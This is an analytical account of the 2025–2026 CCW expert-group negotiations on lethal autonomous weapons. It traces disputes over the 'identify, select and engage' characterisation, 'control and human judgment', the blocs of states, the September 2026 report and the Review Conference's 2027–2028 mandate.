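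Acheson lists "identify" among the words that the Chair put back in December, so it had dropped out of the draft for a time. Liu reported that delegations at the September session generally agreed on selection and engagement but not on identification, partly because they meant different things by it. Some used the word for the whole process from finding a new target to matching the intended one, and others only for classifying an object as the intended target.

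If identifying means recognising a launcher as a launcher, the text covers the munition, which does this with its own sensors. But the officer found the battery, so if identifying includes that step, the munition is not covered under a cumulative test.

The Chair added sub-paragraph A to fix this. Under it, a system is not excluded just because a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". For example, a munition stays within Box I when an officer loads the length, shape and heat signature of a launcher. The provision also stops governments from avoiding the rules simply by writing a target list, which nearly every real system needs.

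At the Chair's consultation in January 2026, a few observers thought sub-paragraph A was inadequate. They had some reason to, because it removes one ground for exclusion but does not define "identify". If the officer had marked the four launchers individually, a government could argue that she had identified the targets, which is more than setting parameters. Returning to "select and engage" would have been clearer. The text probably does not do so because any state that wanted all three functions could block it.

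India would have excluded more systems than the December wording. It distinguished a human "in the loop", who takes part in the decision to attack, from a human "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. India would exclude any system with a person in or on the loop for even one of the three functions. The Chair's text instead covers systems based on what they "can" do without intervention. A ship's gun that can fire at incoming missiles by itself would meet that description even while a sailor watches it, but India would exclude it.

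Germany asked for the words "without further intervention", because any weapon requires some human action before launch. Otherwise, it said, the text would cover only fully autonomous weapons and the two-tier approach would lose its purpose. The December version does not include "further", but its reference to intervention "in the execution of these tasks" has much the same effect.

Two smaller changes also affect who and what the text covers. Sierra Leone, like Minor and Moyes, had worried that "an integrated combination" of weapons and components might mean a single physical unit. A drone that receives its targets from software on a distant server could then fall outside the text. The Chair fixed this by writing "functionally integrated". He also replaced "user" with "operator", although Australia and the ICRC had defended "user" because it includes the commanders who plan and decide on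 attacks.

Sub-paragraph C allows for later changes to the characterisation and for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", without naming any. In den Bosch had told the New York meeting in May that existing defensive systems were among the most controversial points, and India wanted to exempt uncrewed vehicles too. States could therefore accept a fairly broad Box I, knowing they might narrow it later.

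### The states ready to negotiate

On the last day of the session, Brazil delivered a statement for 39 parties to the convention and three observers, Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand. Ireland, Norway and Switzerland had helped to draft it. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) calls the rolling text a work in progress but a "sufficient basis to fulfil the mandate of this GGE in its current form" and to negotiate an instrument. The signatories expected to resolve the remaining differences before the mandate ended in 2026, wanted to leave any still unresolved to the negotiations, and said they were ready to start negotiating "within the CCW".

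Campaigners described the event a little generously. Stop Killer Robots' *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2025) counts 42 supporters, one third of the convention's 128 parties, but the 42 include observers, and without them the share is 30 per cent. The signatories also did not mention a treaty. They used the mandate's word, "instrument", which could equally mean a political declaration. They referred to the calls for urgent action by the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC, who both want binding rules, but did not commit to that outcome.

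Nineteen of the 39 parties were European and twelve Latin American. France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan gave the group some military weight. The United States, Russia, China, India, Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey did not sign, so France was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that signed. The Netherlands did not sign either, presumably because its ambassador was chairing the talks.

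The sponsors then reissued the statement for the November meeting of the convention's parties as Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland's *Working paper* (2025), numbered CCW/MSP/2025/WP.5. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria had joined, while Malawi and Samoa no longer appeared. The total therefore rose from 42 states in September to 44, made up of 42 parties to the convention and two observers. The substance remained the same. Both documents predate the rolling text of 18 December, so the signatories had not endorsed the return of "identify" to Box I.

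The 42 parties that signed were ready to negotiate only "within the CCW". This reassured states that feared a separate treaty process, but it also meant that the 42 needed the consent of governments that had not signed.

### The eleven states with their own draft

Eleven states that did not sign Brazil's statement had submitted their own text, WP.7, which Reaching Critical Will lists as "Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems". The sponsors were Australia, Britain, Canada, Czechia, Estonia, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, South Korea and the United States.

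Governments write treaties in articles, so these states were prepared to draft rules in some detail. The subtitle refers to both prohibitions and regulations, in line with the two-tier approach, and bases them on IHL. That fits the American argument in March that IHL contains no separate requirement of human control. The title also omits the word "lethal", although the United States had insisted that the group's mandate covered only lethal systems.

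All ten of the other sponsors are military allies of the United States, but France, Germany, Italy and most other western European members of NATO supported Brazil's statement, so alliances do not explain the division. Fear of Russia does not explain it very well either. Among the countries that border Russia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland sponsored the draft articles, while Finland and Norway signed with Brazil.

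Some governments worked with both groups. UNODA's 2025 document list includes WP.8, a joint paper by ten states. Four of them (Denmark, Germany, Portugal and Sweden) had signed Brazil's statement, and five (Australia, Britain, Canada, Estonia and Poland) had sponsored the draft articles. The tenth, Singapore, belonged to neither group. Czechia, another sponsor of the draft articles, submitted a separate paper, WP.5 of the expert group.

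The eleven did not reject the forum either. In a paper for the November meeting, Australia (2025) remained convinced that the CCW could deal with new weapons technologies and credited the group's mandate with making constructive discussions possible. The two groups of states disagreed mainly over whether the Chair's text was ready to be the basis for negotiations.

### Russia, China and India

Russia had opened the year by promising the Chair "all necessary cooperation". According to the UN transcript, most of its statement at the first meeting dealt with its usual conditions for the participation of non-governmental organisations, though it said it valued their technical and legal expertise. On substance, Russia held that existing law was enough and that damage to objects was outside the subject, which left little for an instrument to cover.

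China's position was more favourable to a treaty in principle. In October 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a statement supporting negotiations on a legally binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". China wanted consensus on the working characterisation and the scope of regulation before negotiations began. In a paper for the November meeting, China (2025) called the CCW the most appropriate forum and hoped for substantive progress as soon as possible.

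It is less clear how much China would agree to prohibit. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* summarises a 2022 Chinese working paper that defined a system as unacceptable only if it had all five of these traits: it is lethal, allows no human intervention, cannot be terminated, has indiscriminate effects, and evolves beyond control. A weapon with a working off switch would therefore fall outside the prohibition. Since armies would presumably want an off switch anyway, China could support a treaty on these terms without giving up much.

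India would prohibit only the use of fully autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. It accepted that the group should find suitable regulations for the use of other LAWS, but wanted each state to implement them under its own policies. In its view, fail-safe mechanisms, testing standards and regular training could be voluntary. Its position on human control had softened slightly. India (2025) told the September session that it was "not entirely opposed" to the Chair's phrase, provided the group first agreed on the phrase's meaning.

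For Russia, India and China, what they would be agreeing to depended largely on the argument over Box I. Russia and India defined lethal autonomous weapons so narrowly that many existing and planned weapons would fall outside the definition, and China wanted the definition agreed before negotiations started. The joint statement's signatories wanted to start negotiating first and settle the remaining points along the way.

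### The November meeting

On 23 October the Chair briefed UN members in New York. According to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* (2025), states still disagreed over the scope of the prohibitions and over legal or political measures, and the Chair planned a new version of the rolling text. Brazil's group might have pressed its case next at the annual meeting of the convention's parties, originally scheduled for 12 to 14 November.

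The meeting lasted 31 minutes. According to Varella's *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2025), its Ugandan president had accepted the post on the understanding that the meeting would last a single day and cover only necessary administrative decisions. Delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report. In its *Working paper* (2025), Brazil regretted that procedural impasses had prevented substantive discussion for the third year in a row and that the Chair had been unable to present an oral report. The joint working paper is dated 26 November, two weeks after the meeting.

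The parties set the calendar for 2026. The expert group would meet from 2 to 6 March and from 31 August to 4 September, and the Review Conference would open on 16 November. The Eastern European states had given up their right to nominate the conference's president, so the turn passed to the Non-Aligned Movement, which had not yet found a candidate.

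## The 2026 sessions and the Review Conference

When the expert group met again in March 2026, over 40 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By the end of the week, over 70 had, including a group of African states (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*).

### From the rolling text to a final report

In the March debate on Box III, the United States again refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations replied that this wording was too weak to protect civilians or uphold the law. The American phrase would require a commander to be honest and careful, but it does not mention any power to limit or recall the weapon.

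Varella linked the American position to a dispute between the US Department of War and the AI company Anthropic, whose terms of use bar its model Claude from use in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. The department pressed Anthropic to change those terms. When Anthropic refused, the government designated it a "supply chain risk". The dispute cannot fully explain the American position, since the US delegation had raised the same objection a year earlier.

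On 6 March delegations discussed where to put the agreed elements in the final report. According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan's delegate recalled the end of the 2023 session, when the group went through its text after midnight and deleted almost everything. He and Austria's delegate leaned towards putting the elements in an annex, as the group had done with its guiding principles. Belgium wanted a report that preserved the text without requiring every delegation to endorse every word. The Chair eventually put the elements in the conclusions, and delegations negotiated them paragraph by paragraph.

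UNODA lists a new rolling text from 5 June and a draft report from 7 July. Delegations were still negotiating on the evening of Friday 4 September, the last day of the final session, so the Chair asked them to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline without changing its official date. They adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the Dutch foreign minister's announcement that 128 states had reached consensus. The convention has 128 parties, and none had objected.

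### Which weapons the final report covers

Paragraph 25 of the report used the characterisation from Box I, and delegations reopened both 2025 disputes about it. On 31 August the Chair suggested adding "with lethal force" after "identify, select and engage a target". The next day Israel, Japan and Greece supported the addition, according to the United Nations transcript. Belgium feared it would exclude weapons with no inherent lethal capability, such as cyber weapons. Norway and Canada preferred a Swiss compromise, "with force".

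Before the adoption, the Chair read out the understandings on which the group had proceeded. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that the test is what a system "is capable of", including how it engages a target, and not its primary function or its designers' purpose. The group had considered and rejected proposals based on those two criteria. This largely settles the case of a drone built only to wreck radar antennas, which is covered if its warhead can also kill the radar's crew. Belgium had feared that systems that cannot kill anybody would be left out, and they probably are.

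The report also excludes some systems whose targets people have chosen. The Chair had suggested that this exclusion should apply only if people also determine the "moment of engagement". Israel objected that the critical issue is who chooses the target. China pointed out that armies have used weapons set off by the target since the First World War, and that their operators cannot know the moment in advance. Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement" instead, and the United States "timing of attack". *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, says the final version covers systems that can cause death and excludes those for which people determine both the specific target and the timing of the attack.

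A "specific group of targets" can also trigger the exclusion. The Chair's example was a particular formation that the attackers have identified, as opposed to a category from which the system chooses. Norway's delegate had given a similar one, a particular tank convoy moving down a particular road.

Under these rules, the loitering munition sent against a battery of four missile launchers is easier to classify than it was in December. The officer who found the battery has determined a specific group of targets. The munition remains within the characterisation if it selects the time of the strike. If the officer also sets the time, the munition probably falls outside, even though it still selects which launcher to hit.

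### "Control and human judgment"

The final report uses the phrase "control and human judgment", which the United States and South Korea had wanted in March 2025. Israel, which had feared that the old phrase implied constant control, welcomed the new word order in the second 2026 session, according to the UN transcript. Britain argued that armed forces also control weapons through procedures and technical limits, and that the essential thing is for a human to make the legal judgment.

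Portugal maintained that control must be inherently human. Greece accepted the new order because the rest of the draft paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control. Ireland wanted to require more than a judgement before launch, and proposed that people "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds.

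Singapore's example is a good argument against requiring a person to intervene in every engagement. It is a weaker argument against requiring that people be able to shut a system down, which a crew can do between attacks. The ICRC took a position between the two. As in 2025, it did not ask for direct control of the weapon, but it considered the measures that follow the phrase a mandatory minimum. It also noted that some of them require only that a user be able to take certain actions, such as deactivating the weapon, not that she take them. Canada disagreed and said the measures should depend on the context.

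The measures in the final report include a responsible human chain of command, limits on target types, duration and area, and the ability to deactivate a weapon where feasible. The December text had also listed a limit on the number of engagements. The Chair's suggestions during the session left it out, and Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked him to restore it. A maximum of three attacks was one of the simplest limits for the commander in the valley to set and check.

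Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the phrase creates no standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant direct control. Human Rights Watch welcomed the same report for affirming that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. The wording allows both readings, which explains how it could stay in the report.

### What the group removed

| Subject | December 2025 text | Final report, September 2026 |
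|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Law that the human role must secure | International law, in particular IHL | IHL only, or "international law applicable in armed conflict" (accounts differ) |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | No reference |
| Design and development | States must take the rules of Box III into account | No reference |
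| Manufacture, stockpiling and transfer of unlawful systems | States "shall refrain" | No paragraph |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Absent, but back in the July 2026 draft | No reference |

Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States among the states that had insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The following week, Austria told the preparatory committee for the Review Conference that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

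On 3 September the American delegate had described his concerns as largely technical. According to the United Nations transcript, he wanted the report to state legal principles accurately and mark whatever was not law, because the states in the room belonged to different treaties. The request was fair, and it helps to explain how the draft treated legal reviews. The December text had only recommended them. By the last evening the draft apparently used "must", judging by a statement on the record from Turkey, which is not party to Additional Protocol I, that the word binds each state only to the extent of its existing obligations.

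The same argument does not justify removing predictability and the three related terms, because a recommendation about engineering does not have to use legal terms. The Chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the four terms as agreed terms of IHL, and added explanations of what they meant in this context.

Human Rights Watch reported that the final version had narrowed its reference from all international law to IHL. But according to the United Nations transcript, the Chair told the preparatory committee that control and human judgment must ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". Britain and the United States had favoured this phrase, which comes from the convention's preamble, during the session. It leaves some room to argue that human rights law, which Panama and Bangladesh wanted the text to cover, still applies. Israel had asked for a reference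 to IHL alone.

The report again calls for measures against bias in AI models as well as in data, although the Chair had removed the mention of models in December. Despite the loss of "design and development", its measures still cover several stages of a weapon's life, not only its use on the battlefield. In a paper for the Review Conference, the ICRC nevertheless concluded that the group had confirmed general principles of IHL without agreeing on the content of specific prohibitions. It named two missing prohibitions, on weapons that target people and on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict.

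### Support before the Review Conference

In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 parties to the convention. By early September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states, including 70 parties. Those 70 made up 55 per cent of the convention's 128 parties, up from 42 parties, or a third, in November 2025.

On 29 October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, in which all UN members can vote on disarmament questions, adopted a resolution by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. It called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. An "instrument" need not be binding, so the 163 votes cannot be counted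 as support for a treaty. Halfway through the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Its total does refer to binding rules, though it counts states rather than CCW parties.

The General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority, but it cannot give the CCW's expert group a mandate. That requires consensus among the convention's members, so the supporters needed the agreement of every member among the five states that had voted no.

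### The competing mandates

In September, Russia told the preparatory committee that it wanted a new mandate that was acceptable to all and kept the group as "a forum for discussions". Austria replied that another mandate for discussion would not resolve any issue the group had failed to settle in its last week. By mid-November, governments had several concrete proposals to consider.

| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
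|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft to the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, chair of the committee responsible for LAWS | New protocol | Draft to the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report to the 2031 Review Conference | 10 a year |
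| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided nature | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

The seven countries argued that states should deal with the remaining disagreements while negotiating, because another round of discussion would only repeat them. Schialer's proposal, dated 23 October, kept the goal of a protocol but gave states an extra year. A European proposal left the legal status open.

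The United States argued that governments could revise a non-binding document more easily as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it immediately, without ratification. It also maintained that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and repeated its 2025 argument that autonomy can spare civilians. The point about revision is serious, because the group spent much of its time describing a changing technology. But the proposed timetable weakens the point about speed, because the first American document would have appeared a year or more after either draft protocol, although a protocol would then have needed ratification.

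### A conference without an agenda

The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda that day. Russia objected to the role of observers, the issue over which it had also held up the 2024 annual meeting.

The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. As a result, they could not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working, which is the main purpose of a review conference. They also failed to agree on the preamble to a final declaration. The conference's final document records these failures, as 日本時事新聞 reports, but does not name the states that objected or give their reasons.

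Press accounts of the outcome differ, partly because some were published before the talks ended. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) reported on the afternoon of 20 November that the conference had adopted a final declaration, but delegations were still negotiating. They finished shortly before five the next morning, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. They adopted, with oral amendments, a final document (CCW/CONF.VII/11) that contains the new mandate.

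The last obstacle was the word "negotiate". An overwhelming majority of states wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, but Russia refused to accept the word, so the parties settled on "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

### The mandate for 2027 and 2028

The conference endorsed the elements in the September report and told the expert group to build on them. The group is to produce an instrument, "without prejudging its nature", that sets out the principles and requirements of IHL for LAWS and how states should implement them. The group must consider how existing law applies, which measures would help states comply, and whether states need to codify and develop the law further.

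The group must also recommend the instrument's legal nature and form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. It will meet for ten days a year. In 2027 it will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. Its chair will brief the parties' annual meeting, scheduled for 10 to 12 November 2027, and the group will report to the 2028 meeting.

The new mandate is a modest step beyond that of 2023. The group must now elaborate the instrument itself rather than only its elements, and it has two years instead of three. The deadline matches Schialer's proposal, and the number of meeting days matches the American one. "Elaborating" a text by consensus may look much like negotiating it. Russia's objection to the word "negotiating" mattered because the parties also dropped the commitment to a protocol that the treaty's supporters had attached to it.

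The group will find it harder to agree on a recommendation about legal form than on a draft. It works by consensus, so the United States or Russia can block a recommendation for a protocol, and any supporter of a treaty can block one for a non-binding document.

### Reactions

Thöni was the most positive. He expected the next phase to clarify which weapons IHL prohibits and which are lawful but can be regulated by states, according to *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (2026), an article from the Chinese service of Sputnik, Russia's state news agency. The September report makes this look optimistic, since the group had just spent three years on that question without agreeing on any prohibition specific to autonomous weapons.

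The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, but it saw a strong signal in the overwhelming majority that had favoured negotiations. It repeated its call for a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the others.

Stop Killer Robots complained that states had not set out a clear path to a binding instrument. Before the conference, it had urged them to reject any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol or specified no outcome, calling it "a meaningless waste of resources". The states that supported a treaty accepted such a mandate anyway. They could have blocked it under the consensus rule, but the expert group would then have had no mandate, and the CCW would have had no forum for developing the September elements.
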